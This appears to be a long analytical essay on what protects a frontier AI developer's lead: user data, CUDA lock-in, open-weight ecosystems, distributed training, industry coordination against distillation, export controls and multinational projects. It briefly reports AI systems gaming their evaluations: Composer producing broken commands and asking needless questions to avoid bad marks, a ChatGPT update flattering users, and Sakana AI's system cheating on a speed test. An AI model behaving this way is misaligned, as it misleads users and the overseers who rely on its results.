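More feedback can also make a model worse. During training, Composer learned to avoid bad marks by producing broken commands and to put off difficult edits by asking unnecessary questions. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. People may reward an answer that pleases them even if it is wrong.

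Even when user data improves a product, rivals may be able to copy the improvement. Human feedback helped give the first ChatGPT its friendly manner, and From the New World's *Why You're Wrong About AI Data* notes that every major laboratory then copied that manner, partly through distillation. The leading product shows much of what its developer learned from users, so rivals can imitate it without those users.

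Cursor built Composer 2.5 from the same open-weight model as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, as Chowdhry (2026) reports in *Cursor*. In one comparison of coding agents, Composer 2.5 cost an average of $0.44 per task, while Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting cost $4.14, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Anyone could have downloaded the same starting model, so any advantage Composer has over it must come from Cursor's work. But that work included larger training runs and better simulated environments, and no one has published how much the users' data contributed.

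### Memory as a switching cost

Personal memory is the clearest example of within-user learning in chatbots. In April 2025, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations. An assistant that knows someone's job, projects and preferred style saves them from explaining these again, and they lose that convenience if they switch to another assistant.

Switching assistants may be fairly easy because a short written summary can hold much of the information an assistant has stored about a user. Anthropic lets users import such summaries into Claude from other assistants and export them again. European data protection law also entitles people to a portable copy of personal data they have given a company, though it is less clear whether this covers conclusions the company has drawn about them. Years of shared files and half-finished projects would be harder to move.

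Old memories also lose value. *The Editor and the Algorithm*, a study of online news, found that personal data improved recommendations much more than pooled data did. But the benefit of more personal data soon diminished, and performance fell quickly when the data was out of date. If chatbots behave similarly, a new assistant could become nearly as useful as the old one after a few weeks of regular use.

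### Limits set by privacy terms and contracts

A company can have many users and still get little training data from them. OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on business customers' data by default, which excludes much of the professional work most useful for improving a model.

Consumers can also refuse to let their chats be used for training. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking them for permission. It said it would keep their data for up to five years if they agreed and for 30 days if they didn't.

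Suppose a leader has ten times a rival's users but can train on data from only a fifth of them, while the rival can use data from all of its own. The leader has only twice as much usable data. By the earlier formula, its error would be 7% lower than the rival's at *b* = 0.1 or 29% lower at *b* = 0.5, compared with 21% or 68% if all its users agreed to let it train on their data. A developer could change its terms to get more data, but might lose the customers who chose it for privacy.

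### Paid experts and synthetic data as substitutes

A rival with few users can pay people for feedback. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. If experts charged $100 an hour and took half an hour per example, 10,000 examples would cost $500,000, a small sum for a frontier developer.

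But most of the requests the contractors worked on came from OpenAI's customers. A lawyer can judge whether a contract is sound, but is less able to guess what thousands of other people will ask an assistant to do with one. Paid experts can therefore replace users' judgments better than they can replace users' requests.

Synthetic data works best in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, so the developer doesn't have to wait for customers to rate them. Customers are harder to imitate. Cursor finds that simulating a programmer's computer is much easier than simulating the programmer, who may change the goal halfway through or give vague instructions.

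*Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, from the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, argues that large companies' private data collections do not keep newcomers out, because AI developers can buy training data or get it free. This is probably true of much of the text used to build a model. But a record of how people react to a company's newest model doesn't exist until people use it, and then only that company has it, unless the company sells it or it leaks.

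### What a thief would still lack

If a rival stole all of a leader's files, it would get the trained model, which contains the benefit of past feedback. It might also get stored conversations and users' saved memories, but it would not get the data users generate after the theft. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, makes a similar distinction about competition, arguing that market power increasingly comes from controlling how future data arises and who can access it, not from accumulating datasets.

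The leader's remaining advantage from user data a year after a theft depends on how quickly the stolen data goes out of date. Suppose the thief takes three years of logs, and the leader then collects ten times as much new data as the thief. If old data keeps its full value, after a year the leader has 4 years' worth and the thief has 3.1, so the leader's error is only 2.5% lower at *b* = 0.1, or 12% lower at *b* = 0.5. If data is useless after a year, the leader has ten times as much useful data, and its error is 21% or 68% lower, respectively.

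User data that ages quickly protects a leader better against a one-off theft but less well against a competitor that wins over its customers, since the competitor doesn't have to match years of accumulated records. Cursor's Tab is an extreme case. Its training method needs users' reactions to the current model's suggestions, and each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours, according to ZenML's *LLMOps database*. Old logs would be little use for this method, although a thief could still learn from them in other ways.

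A company that stole a competitor's saved memories of its users would have difficulty using them openly. If it showed new customers details from their conversations with the competitor, it would reveal the theft.

Data from users helps the leader stay ahead in products that keep improving with use, but it does not stop a thief from using the capabilities a stolen model already has.

If a rival could continuously steal the leader's user logs, even the leader's commercial advantage would weaken, because the rival would learn from those users almost as soon as the leader did. Prüfer and Schottmüller find that markets stop tipping toward one dominant firm when competitors share user data, and continuing theft would be a form of involuntary sharing. Resold conversation logs and distillation could have a similar but smaller effect.

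User data also gives the leader less protection against a rival that has many users of its own. China had about 515 million users of generative AI by June 2025, according to CNNIC, the country's official internet information centre. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their services there, so Chinese developers can learn from those users without having to win them away from ChatGPT or Claude.

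## Participation by developers and contributors as a moat

A leader benefits from its users' data and may also benefit from their work. Programmers write tools for its system, students learn to use it, and volunteers fix its faults. A rival that steals the system doesn't get these people, although it can try to win them over or make their tools run on its own system.

### Why inventors can lose to imitators

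EMI, a British electronics and music company, introduced the CT scanner in the early 1970s. Its inventor, Godfrey Hounsfield, shared a Nobel prize in 1979, but by then American rivals led the market. Hospitals that bought scanners needed training, support and repairs, which General Electric was much better equipped to provide than EMI. David Teece discusses the case in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986).

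A scanner sells poorly without training and repairs, which makes them complementary assets. Teece distinguishes such assets by how closely they depend on the product. A shoe factory can make almost any brand of shoe, whereas a container port and a container ship are of little use without each other. When an invention is easy to copy, Teece expects much of the profit to go to whoever owns the assets it needs.

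Computer chips and the programs written for them depend on each other, but people outside the chip companies write most of the programs. The publisher Tim O'Reilly introduced the phrase "architecture of participation" in 2004 for designs that let outsiders contribute without asking permission. In the 1990s, Netscape and Microsoft built as many features as they could into their web servers. The developers of Apache, a free web server, kept it small and let anyone write extensions, and it became by far the most popular. A free licence was not enough to attract contributors. OpenOffice had one, but few outsiders contributed because it was hard to change one part of the program without changing the rest. Unix attracted many contributors even though AT&T owned it.

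O'Reilly concludes that modularity was Apache's moat. But he also argues that a market stays open when people can easily swap components, and a modular design makes Apache easier to replace. A leader therefore has the strongest moat when outsiders can easily add to its system but can't easily leave it.

### CUDA and the cost of leaving it

CUDA, the software that Nvidia released in 2007 for programming its chips, comes close to this combination. It includes a compiler, which turns a programmer's code into instructions for the chip, and tools for finding errors and measuring speed. Its libraries provide ready-made routines for multiplying matrices, running neural networks and passing data between chips. Most of CUDA is free, but its licence and design tie it to Nvidia's hardware.

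Nvidia reported in early 2024 that 4.7 million developers used CUDA and other Nvidia tools. Some of these developers improve Nvidia's products without working for the company. In 2022, Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford published FlashAttention, a faster way to perform a central step in language models, and used it to train GPT-2 up to three times as fast. They wrote it for Nvidia's chips, so users of other chips had to wait for someone to adapt it.

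Most AI developers never write CUDA code. They use PyTorch, a free toolkit that also runs on chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD. The difficulty in switching to AMD lies in the speed and reliability of the lower-level routines that PyTorch relies on. In December 2024, SemiAnalysis compared AMD's MI300X with Nvidia's H100 on matrix multiplication. The AMD chip was rated about a third faster, at 1,307 trillion operations a second against 989, but in the test it reached only about 620, while the H100 reached about 720. SemiAnalysis blamed AMD's software, and AMD has since fixed many of the faults.

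Whether a company should switch depends on how much it spends on chips. If adapting and maintaining its software costs *F* dollars a year and the other chips do the same work for a fraction *d* less, switching pays when annual spending on chips exceeds

*F*/*d*.

If a company needed 50 engineers at $1 million a year each to move off CUDA, and the move cut its computing costs by 20%, it would break even at $250 million a year in computing costs. Switching would save money for a frontier developer, which spends far more than that, but a university laboratory spends far less and will stay with CUDA.

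The largest developers have turned to chips other than Nvidia's. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips. Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia's. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to use 6 gigawatts of AMD chips, and AMD offered it the right to buy up to about a tenth of AMD's shares for almost nothing if certain targets were met. The offer suggests that even a very large customer wanted compensation for helping to establish a second supplier.

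CUDA has also survived a partial version of the full-copy test. In February 2022, the group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network, claimed to have taken a terabyte of data, and published some of Nvidia's source code. Over the next three financial years, Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $15 billion to $115 billion. The test was partial because nobody has shown that the thieves got everything, Western competitors could not lawfully use the code, and demand for AI chips grew sharply. But a rival with every line of CUDA would still have to tune the libraries for its own chips and persuade developers to support those chips.

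### Translation layers and AI-written code

Several programs make it easier to move away from CUDA. AMD's HIP closely follows CUDA's commands, so a converter can translate much of the source code by changing names. Triton, OpenAI's programming language, lets developers write a routine once and compile it for Nvidia or AMD chips. ZLUDA goes further by running compiled CUDA programs on other companies' chips. AMD funded its development for a time, but in 2024 it asked the programmer to withdraw the code he had released, and he had to rebuild much of it.

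Nvidia's licence forbids users from reverse-engineering the output of its tools to run it on other chips. This legal chokepoint protects a soft moat, at least against companies that courts can reach.

AI could make translation much easier, since a computer can check whether a rewritten routine gives the right answer and how fast it runs. *KernelBench* (2025), a Stanford paper, tested models on writing 250 GPU routines. Even the best models matched PyTorch's speed on the first attempt in fewer than a fifth of cases, but models have improved greatly since. In May 2025, Google reported that its AlphaEvolve system had sped up a routine for training Gemini by 23%, and that such work now took days instead of months. The routine was for Google's own chips, so AI can help with this work outside CUDA too.

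Automatic checks can also mislead. The Japanese company Sakana AI claimed in February 2025 that its system had made some routines 10 to 100 times as fast, then admitted that the system had cheated on the test.

AI coding assistants could strengthen an established platform as well as weaken it. O'Reilly describes a team led by Drew Breunig that avoided React, a popular tool for building web pages, because AI models have learned it so well that they produce much the same design for everyone. Similarly, a programmer who asks an assistant for a fast GPU routine without naming a chip will probably get code in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. AI may therefore make it easier to move existing programs to other chips while leading programmers to write new ones for Nvidia's.

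### Who builds on open-weight models

Open-weight models attract a different kind of participation, in which people download the weights, train them further for a particular job, and publish the result as a derived model. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, held more than two million public models by 2025, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). Free programs such as Ollama let people run compressed versions on their own computers.

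Chinese model families overtook American ones in 2025. A Stanford policy brief, *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), reports that Chinese developers' models had 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, against 15.8% for American ones. Chinese models were also the base for 63% of the new derived models uploaded that September. By Hugging Face's count in spring 2026, Chinese models had 41% of downloads over the previous year, and Alibaba's Qwen family had more than 113,000 derived models. The 17.1% and 41% figures probably rest on different methods, so the difference between them exaggerates the growth.

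Download counts are a rough measure of use. An automated test may download the same small model thousands of times, while a company that downloads a model once may serve it to millions of people. Counts of derived models include many experiments that nobody uses.

A company that publishes its models gains engineers who know them and free software that runs them well, and it may also gain some say over standards. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave similar reasons for publishing the Llama models in 2024. He wanted the industry to build around them so that Meta would never depend on a competitor's platform, and he said Meta didn't need to sell access to models.

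But improvements to a model don't return to its publisher as readily as improvements to a program. A volunteer who fixes a bug in Linux can send the maintainers a few changed lines to add to the next version. Training changes millions or billions of weights at once, and the publisher usually can't combine a thousand derived models into a better one. In O'Reilly's terms, the weights are closer to OpenOffice than to Apache. Addy Osmani, an engineer quoted by O'Reilly, says almost nobody he works with changes weights. They rewrite what surrounds the model, such as its instructions and the program that lets it use tools.

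Permissive licences also let companies keep their improvements private, as Cursor has with its Composer models.

### How the publisher of a free model earns money

An open-weight developer can charge for running its model, as DeepSeek and Moonshot do, but other companies can run the same model without having paid for its training. Suppose training cost $100 million and running the model costs $0.50 per million tokens. To recover the training cost over 100 trillion tokens, the developer has to charge at least $1.50 per million, while a competitor can make a profit at $0.60.

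*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) concludes that companies can't keep giving away models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Some have done so thus far by earning money elsewhere. Alibaba sells cloud computing, and customers who adopt Qwen may rent its servers. Alibaba has also kept some of its strongest models closed. Red Hat built a large business on Linux by selling support to companies. Red Hat's founder, Bob Young, told O'Reilly that customers were really buying control.

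Licences can recover a little of the value. Moonshot let anyone use Kimi K2 but required products with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. This requirement brings Moonshot publicity but no income.

### What became of the Google memo

A Google researcher wrote the "We Have No Moat" memo in spring 2023, soon after the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked. He argued that volunteers were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. He predicted that customers would not pay for a restricted model if free ones were comparable, and called Meta the clear winner because so many outsiders were building on its model.

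Part of his evidence was weak. He used a chart that showed Vicuna, a volunteer model derived from LLaMA, at 92% of ChatGPT's quality, but the scores came from another AI model. Gudibande and colleagues found the same month that models of this kind had mostly learned ChatGPT's style.

He was right that no laboratory would keep a long technical lead, since the best open models are now only a few months behind. But customers still pay for closed models. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found that open models handled only 13% of American companies' AI workloads in mid-2025, down from 19% six months earlier. He predicted that customers wouldn't pay for closed models if open ones were comparable, and many customers evidently don't consider a model comparable if it is four months old or if they have to run it themselves.

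He was wrong about Meta, whose position was protected by developers' participation for about a year. According to the ATOM Project, which campaigns for American open models, the share of new derived language models based on Llama fell from about half in late 2024 to 15% a year later, while Qwen's rose above 40%. Woodward and Rogoyski likewise write that American companies such as Meta pioneered open-weight release and Chinese companies now lead it. Meta had the tools, the tutorials and the name, but its Llama 4 models disappointed developers in April 2025, and many started their next project from a better model.

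### How easily customers change model providers

For a programmer using a closed model, switching providers can take only a few minutes. Many companies accept requests in OpenAI's API format, so the programmer changes the web address, access key and model name. DeepSeek and Moonshot also accept Anthropic's format, which lets people use DeepSeek and Moonshot models in Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools and data, and has since handed it to a foundation. A company that connects its database through the protocol can keep that connection when it changes models.

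The remaining work of switching models takes longer. A company may have to adjust its instructions to the new model, repeat its tests, and have its lawyers and security staff approve the new supplier. A product that makes one call to a model needs little of this, but an agent that works through hundreds of steps may fail in new ways.

Menlo Ventures surveyed 150 technical leaders and found that over the previous year, 11% had changed providers, 66% had moved to a newer model from the same provider, and 23% had changed nothing. Yet OpenAI's share of business spending on models had fallen from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25%, and Anthropic had overtaken it with 32%. The survey is small, and Menlo has a stake in the result. The two findings are compatible because the market was growing so fast. Menlo estimates that spending rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in about six months. A provider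 that began with half of the $3.5 billion and kept all of it, but won no new business, would end with 21% of the $8.4 billion.

A provider can therefore keep its customers and still lose its lead, because established habits do little to attract new projects, where most of the money in AI is going.

People switch models faster when they have to change almost nothing else. OpenRouter, a service that offers hundreds of models through one API, reported in December 2025 that Chinese open-weight models had grown from 1.2% of its weekly traffic in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks. Its customers are not typical, because they chose it partly because they like to switch. Even so, some of them stayed for months with the first model that solved their problem.

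Developers have stayed with CUDA much more consistently than with any language model. A program written for CUDA depends on thousands of exact commands, and one wrong result can break it. Competing language models all accept instructions in ordinary English, so developers can switch between them more easily.

### A model that no participant holds whole

Long proposes an alternative to open weights, whose publisher gives up control, and closed models, whose owner has to pay for everything. Many people would train a model together, each holding only a piece of it and receiving a share of the income in proportion to the computing power they contributed. This works only if nobody can take the model and sell it more cheaply elsewhere. Long's demanding standard is that extracting a usable copy must take more computing power than training from scratch.

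Pluralis Research, Long's company, has tested the training part on a real network. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that, from 14 May to 23 June 2026, the company trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Outsiders contributed 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, though at most about 60 took part at once. For the same nominal computing power, the network did 63% as much training as a cluster of H100s would, and its results came close to those of an ordinary training run.

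Pluralis divided the model's layers into seven stages. Each machine ran one stage and returned the result for the next. Without compression, the result for a single piece of text would have been about 671 megabits, which takes more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits a second. Avraham and colleagues cut this a hundredfold using a method from *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) that represents the signals between stages with far fewer numbers.

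The success shows that training spread over the internet does run, at least up to this size, contrary to the claim in Gretzinger's *The Chip, Not the Code* that frontier training done this way "effectively does not run at all" because the connections are too slow. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports another open training run over the internet, of a 72-billion-parameter model. That model scored competitively with ordinary models of similar size, though the training data and methods differed.

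Neither run was near the frontier. Pluralis used about 3 × 10²² operations, while Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. At the same pace, Pluralis's network would have needed about 135 years to match Meta's run. Long argues that payment could attract far more hardware, noting that Bitcoin miners used about 17 gigawatts in 2022, some 70 times what 350,000 H100s would draw. But the miners' chips can only mine, so the comparison shows that payment can attract hardware without showing that suitable AI chips are available.

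The network still depended on its organiser, Pluralis. Outsiders could join only the five middle stages. Pluralis alone ran the first and last stages, kept four machines in each middle stage, and regularly saved copies of the weights. Because it had machines in every stage, Pluralis could apparently have assembled the full model, although Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever had it.

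An attacker could try to do the same by leaving and rejoining until it had collected every stage. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, try to prevent this by changing the pieces every 30 seconds or so. Suppose one stage ends by multiplying its data by a matrix *V* and the next begins by multiplying by *U*. The network picks a random matrix *T* and replaces them with

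*V′ = VT* and *U′ = T*⁻¹*U*.

Since *V′U′ = VU*, the whole model works as before, but combining an old *V* with a new *U* gives the wrong result. With single numbers, 6 × 5 = 30 might become 12 × 2.5 = 30, and a thief who combined the old 6 with the new 2.5 would get 15 instead of 30.

In tests on models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, 10,000 such changes had almost no effect on the answers, and the method added about 3% to the response time. A thief with mismatched pieces of the larger model could repair it by further training, but this would take at least 60% of the computation needed to train it from scratch. That is a lot of computation, but less than the standard that Long set in 2024 requires.

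The protection also depends on the number of stages. If an attacker controls a share *p* of the machines, each of *S* stages has *R* copies, and the network changes the pieces *T* times, Long and colleagues estimate the chance of collecting a matching set as

(*T* − 2)(3*pR*)*ˢ*.

If 3*pR* is 0.1 and there is a change every 30 seconds for a year, the chance is about 10% for seven stages but negligible for 20. The formula is approximate and assumes that most participants are honest. Long and colleagues tested everything on single machines, and their training method needs a different kind of optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) from the one Pluralis used in its public run. Nobody has yet demonstrated a protected model on a real network at a useful scale.

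If shared ownership of a model worked, contributors would have a strong reason to stay, because their shares would have value only inside the network. Competitors could still distil the model from its answers. The owners would also have to agree on who may use the model and who is responsible for harm. Gretzinger expects such groups either to reach no decision or to fall under the control of a small minority. Long's "No-Off Problem" is that no single participant could shut the model down, even if it proved dangerous.

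### Why participation cannot deny a capability

Developers who build on a company's system help it stay ahead, but they don't prevent others from obtaining a capability. CUDA is free to download and runs on smuggled Nvidia chips as well as on legal ones. The shortage of chips, not the software, keeps computing power from Chinese laboratories.

An open-weight publisher has even less control, because it can't take back weights that people have downloaded. Meta's licence for Llama forbade military use, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used an early Llama model to build a tool for intelligence work. Meta called the use unauthorised but had no way to stop it.

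The publisher can still keep its next model closed to retain exclusive control over the model's new capabilities, but it may lose the developers who came for the free weights.

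## Coordination among companies and states as a moat

Other companies and governments can strengthen a leader's position more than volunteer programmers can. Partners who pool chips, researchers, data and customers may be able to build systems that no outsider can match. If members gain from belonging, they have less reason to build a rival system or leak the shared one. A thief who copied all their files would get the current model, but not the money, chips and research the partners contribute the following year. A coalition can be a soft moat as long as its members are better off inside it than outside.

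### When joining beats staying out

Buchanan (1965), in *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, asked how many people should share something like a swimming pool. Each new member reduces what the others pay but makes the pool more crowded. The members should keep admitting people until the saving from one more member no longer makes up for the added crowding. They also need a cheap way to keep others out, since few people will pay for a pool that anyone can enter. *Which Goods Should Be Public?* treats clubs as the natural arrangement for goods that a small group can share fully but a large group can't.

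The same reasoning applies to states that share the cost of an AI project. If the project costs *F*, *n* members split the bill equally, and each gets a benefit *b*, a state should join when

*b − F/n − c > w*,

where *c* is what the club's rules cost it and *w* is the value of its best alternative outside.

Suppose ten countries could share a $10 billion project that is worth $3 billion to each. None would pay for it alone. If they split the cost, each pays $1 billion. If each also values the freedom it gives up under the coalition's rules at $0.5 billion, it comes out $1.5 billion ahead. But if a country can download a free model that is worth $2 billion to it, it gains more by staying out. A coalition therefore needs a chokepoint of its own, and better open-weight models make membership less attractive.

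Real coalitions are also less equal than this one. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that America and China together have about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. All other countries together could add little computing power to an American project, and they would struggle to match the leaders on their own. America's partners can mainly offer researchers, customers, ASML's lithography machines, Korean memory and TSMC's factories.

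Pooling research may also save companies money without putting them ahead of their rivals. In 1987, 14 American chip companies formed Sematech, a research consortium that the US government helped to fund. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that members cut their own research spending by about 9%, presumably because they duplicated less work. American chipmakers regained market share in the early 1990s, but economists disagree about how much Sematech contributed. Three members left the consortium around the same time.

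### Companies that share data on copying

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April that the three rivals had begun sharing information to detect adversarial distillation. They share it through the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023.

Sharing information about distillation helps because distillers spread each campaign's requests over several providers, so no single company sees the whole campaign. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that developers, cloud platforms and resellers compare what they see. If three developers each have an independent 30% chance of spotting a campaign in a given month, and whoever spots it warns the others, all three can act in 66% of cases (1 − 0.7³). Sending a warning takes little effort and reveals almost nothing about how the sender's model works, so competitors can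 easily cooperate on this.

There is little public evidence so far that coordination has produced results. Alibaba's alleged campaign against Claude began 16 days after Bloomberg's report and lasted more than six weeks. OpenAI suspended users connected to Alibaba in June, the same month Anthropic described the campaign to senators. The timing is consistent with a shared warning but doesn't prove there was one.

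Competition law limits how far such cooperation can go. American antitrust law forbids competitors to fix prices and can forbid them to jointly shut out a customer. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of data on cyber threats was unlikely to break the law, and in 2015 Congress passed an explicit exemption. It is less clear whether these protections cover sharing data on distillation through paid accounts, where the customer may have violated a contract without hacking into any system. Exchanging lists of suspicious internet addresses is probably safe, but a joint decision to stop serving certain resellers, or to release new models more slowly, would be much riskier.

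### Allied export controls from COCOM to chipmaking machines

In 1949 the United States and its Western European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) to agree on what they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. Japan joined in 1952. COCOM was not based on a treaty, and each member enforced the common lists under its own laws, but any member could block an exception by objecting.

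COCOM's export controls probably did more to delay Soviet access to technology than to prevent it. Soviet-bloc factories began making copies of IBM's System/360 computers in the early 1970s, seven or eight years after IBM announced the originals. Central planning also held back Soviet computing, so that lag wasn't entirely due to the controls.

The best-known breach involved companies in two member countries. A Toshiba subsidiary sold the Soviet Union milling machines for making submarine propellers, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned firm, supplied the machines' computer controls. The US Congress responded by barring imports from both the Toshiba subsidiary and Kongsberg's trading company for three years. It could punish them because they stood to lose access to the American market.

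COCOM's members dissolved it in 1994, and the looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later. Wassenaar's members, who include Russia, agree on lists of sensitive goods, but each decides for itself what to license. They added spyware to the lists in 2013, but according to the Atlantic Council, some countries never joined, others enforced the rules loosely, and companies moved to wherever the rules were weakest.

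A small group that controls a scarce product can coordinate better. When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking machines to China in October 2022, Japanese and Dutch companies could have taken over much of the business. But Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced DUV machines that September. The Dutch government had blocked sales of the newer EUV machines since 2019.

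The Dutch and Japanese rules kept the best machines out of China, but Chinese factories had time to stock up before the rules took full effect. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, partly because ASML was delivering older orders. Washington later exempted exports from Japan and the Netherlands from much of its 2024 rule on foreign-made chip equipment because both countries had their own controls.

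The allies' willingness to forgo sales depends on what Washington does. Chatham House argues that Washington's policy changes make planning difficult for the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan, and that evasion tends to happen in the gaps between national rules. A Dutch minister may find it hard to defend ASML's lost sales when Nvidia can apply to sell H200 chips to China.

### Access for trusted partners

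A leader can also reward partners with access to a model without sharing its weights. Anthropic's partners for Mythos 5 got a head start over most attackers in finding flaws in their own systems. The US government exempted some of these partners from its June 2026 restrictions.

Those who control access can also trade it for political cooperation. Woodward and Rogoyski expect governments to ask for security commitments, or limits on technological cooperation with China, in return for continued service. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted terms of this kind in a deal that includes a planned five-gigawatt AI campus with American chips. The deal is better evidence that chips give bargaining power than that models do, because the Emirates could replace models more easily.

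Each new partner with access to a dangerous capability is one more organisation that could misuse it or let others in. The government reportedly had this worry about the South Korean company using Mythos. But the developer can cut off a partner whose only access is through an account.

### Nuclear help in exchange for restraint

In December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, which led the United States to offer reactors, fuel and training to countries that promised to use them peacefully. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, turned this into a general bargain. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament.

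President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The bargain probably helped, but so did American promises to defend allies, and their effects are hard to separate. In the mid-1970s, for example, Washington pressed South Korea to give up a French plant for extracting plutonium by threatening both its reactor financing and the alliance. South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976.

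Civil nuclear aid also helped bomb programmes. Canada supplied India with a research reactor, Cirus, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it. India promised to use both peacefully, but it used plutonium from Cirus in its first nuclear test, in 1974, which it called a peaceful explosion. India had never joined the NPT, and no international inspectors checked the reactor. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on stricter export conditions.

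Scholars disagree about whether India was typical. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examined more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements and found that countries receiving help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced a military threat. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) argues that power programmes make a bomb technically easier to build, but also make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and sanctions more costly.

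How much control a supplier keeps depends on what it hands over. A plant for extracting plutonium gives the recipient a lasting ability to make bomb material, whereas a power reactor needs fuel that the supplier can stop sending. Handing over model weights is closer to supplying the plant, and selling access to a model is closer to supplying the fuel. But selling access carries a risk that selling fuel doesn't, because customers can distil the model by training their own on its outputs. Weights are also harder to inspect, since inspectors can weigh plutonium but have no comparable way to count copies of a file.

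### Proposals to build frontier AI together

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests using share ownership to give rivals a common interest. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI capable enough to transform the economy and national security. One or more companies, probably American, would develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments everywhere, including strategic rivals. A single country might hold up to 20%, for instance. A government that owned part of the leading company would profit from its success and so have less reason to race against or sabotage it.

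Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo", so it would be quick to adopt. In the version with one company, the US government could help that company buy its competitors by waiving antitrust enforcement.

A rival state may want the technology more than dividends. If Washington restricted sales of the best systems, Chinese shareholders would still receive money, but China's armed forces would not get the systems. Bostrom accepts that China would probably keep its own projects for this reason, and he expects shareholding to reduce their urgency or scale only at the margin.

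*Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* adds that even the US government may not be able to credibly promise not to seize the company. Bostrom replies that investors still trust American financial commitments, as demand for US bonds shows. This is weak reassurance because he also thinks an AGI company's enormous profits and military importance could make it a more tempting target than today's defence firms.

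Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) favours a government-owned project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its partners created in 1964 to run communications satellites. The founders would be the US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Countries that stayed out but stopped training frontier models would get cheap, restricted access and some of the equity, much as the NPT rewards countries for forgoing nuclear weapons.

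The United States would have 52% of the votes. It could decide most questions alone and block those that need a two-thirds majority, such as releasing weights, but it could not pass them without other votes. Forethought considers this a concession needed to get the United States to participate. Forethought also names slow decisions, weaker information security and concentrated power as the main risks.

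Other proposals leave the United States out. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) calls for a partnership of "bridge powers" and cites the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* argues that no single European government or company can afford to compete in large general-purpose models. Its follow-up, *Building CERN for AI*, proposes starting with European countries and trusted partners such as Canada, and using tiers of membership to protect sensitive technology.

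Airbus and CERN are less encouraging precedents than they look. European governments launched Airbus in 1970, and it took until 2003 to deliver more airliners than Boeing. CERN publishes its results, so it has never had to keep its main product secret.

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* predicts that a joint laboratory would remain two to three generations behind the leaders unless they pause. Leicht's *The Moonshot* points out that even well-funded companies struggle to keep up, and that xAI now rents computing power to its competitor Anthropic. Negotiation alone could take too long. If governments take two years to agree on a treaty and the leader improves by 14 index points a year, the frontier moves 28 points before the laboratory opens, more than three times the recent gap between open and closed models.

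### How more members make a secret harder to keep

Suppose 20 members each hold a copy of the weights, and each has a 2% chance a year of a serious leak. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%.

The project can reduce this risk by letting all 20 use the model while keeping the weights in fewer places.

| Where the weights are | Chance of a leak in one year | In three years |
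|---|---|---|
| With all 20 members | 33% | 70% |
| In three joint data centres | 6% | 17% |
| With one host | 2% | 6% |

A single host would attract more attackers, but even if its risk of theft rose to 10% a year, the weights would be safer than if 20 members held them. Members could still distil the model from its answers, but that would give them less than having the weights.

One careless member can add as much risk as all the others combined. If 19 members each have a 1% chance of a leak and the twentieth has a 20% chance, the chance of at least one leak is 34%, compared with 17% without the twentieth. A coalition that wants to keep a secret should therefore look closely at its weakest member, which a spy would also do.

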